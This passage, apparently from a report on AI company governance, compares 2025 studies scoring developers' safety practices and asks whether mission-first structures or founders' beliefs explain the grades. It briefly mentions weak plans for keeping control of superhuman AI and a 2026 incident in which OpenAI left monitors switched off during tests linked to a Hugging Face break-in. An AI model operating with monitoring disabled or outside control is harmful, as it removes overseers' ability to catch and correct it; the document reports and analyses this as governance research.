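Weiss's objections also apply to a committee required by law. The law can create the seats, but it can't ensure that the members understand the models or can resist an investor who controls the company's money. For example, OpenAI already had a safety committee before the Hugging Face break-in, but its members may not have heard about the warnings. A useful law would also have to specify what the committee must be told, and when.

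### How companies score

Three studies from 2025 each assess AI companies against a common standard. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades developers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, scores the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang and colleagues, examines promises companies made to the Biden administration starting in 2023.

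| Comparison | Sample | Method | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 developers | Experts grade 35 indicators in six areas | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, the other five D or lower |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries | 8% to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | Public evidence on eight commitments | OpenAI highest with 83%; the average was just over half |

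No developer in the index got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities. Stelling and colleagues found that companies rarely quantify the risk they would accept or specify when they would pause development. A company could reach a score of 52% just by adopting the best practices others in the sample already use.

Companies in the White House study scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could only score what companies disclosed, so some of the eleven may guard their weights well but publish nothing about it.

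Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI scored highest in the White House study, but in 2026 it left its monitors switched off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A framework can also score well for a promise to pause that the company later drops. The scores are most useful for finding companies that have made no promise, or one too vague to check.

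### Structure or the founders' beliefs?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers in the AI Safety Index with bodies meant to put the mission first, took the top two places. Luck is a fairly unlikely explanation, since a random ranking would produce this result 1 time in 28. But the founders of both companies were worried about AI before they designed their governance structures, and that worry could have led them to hire safety researchers, publish test results and earn better grades even if their boards had made no difference.

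The index also counts a company's legal structure towards its governance grade, so the grades aren't independent evidence of whether the structure works. Other rankings are less flattering. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM, an ordinary listed company, scored far higher than the self-funded Midjourney.

Small startups are almost absent from these comparisons. Mauhn, Luthien and Conjecture do not train the most advanced models, so there is little reason to include them in the index. The companies that do appear have survived and grown. A startup that refused to release a risky product and then ran out of money would be strong evidence that a commitment can constrain behaviour, but it would probably never be included.

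A better test would compare startups of similar size, with similar products and investors, some with a binding commitment and some without. Researchers would need to ask the founders about their views on risk before the companies chose their structures, so that they could compare founders who were equally worried. They would then follow all the companies, including any that failed, for several years.

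Changes in the law could help researchers separate the effect of a company's legal structure from the effect of its founders' beliefs, because founders don't choose when the law changes. In 2020, Delaware lowered the vote needed to drop public benefit corporation (PBC) status, which made existing PBCs easier to convert without changing their founders' views. Researchers could check whether more PBCs then dropped the status, and whether those companies' conduct changed before they dropped it. They could compare PBCs subject to the lower threshold with those whose charters kept the higher one.

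Researchers should measure how often a company gave up money for safety, and how much. Boards could record each decision in which the two conflicted, including the expected cost of a delay, who objected and what the company did. They could give the records to an independent researcher straight away and publish them a few years later, once the commercial details no longer matter. The records should also include cases where the company went ahead, because a list of delays alone would make any safety committee look effective.
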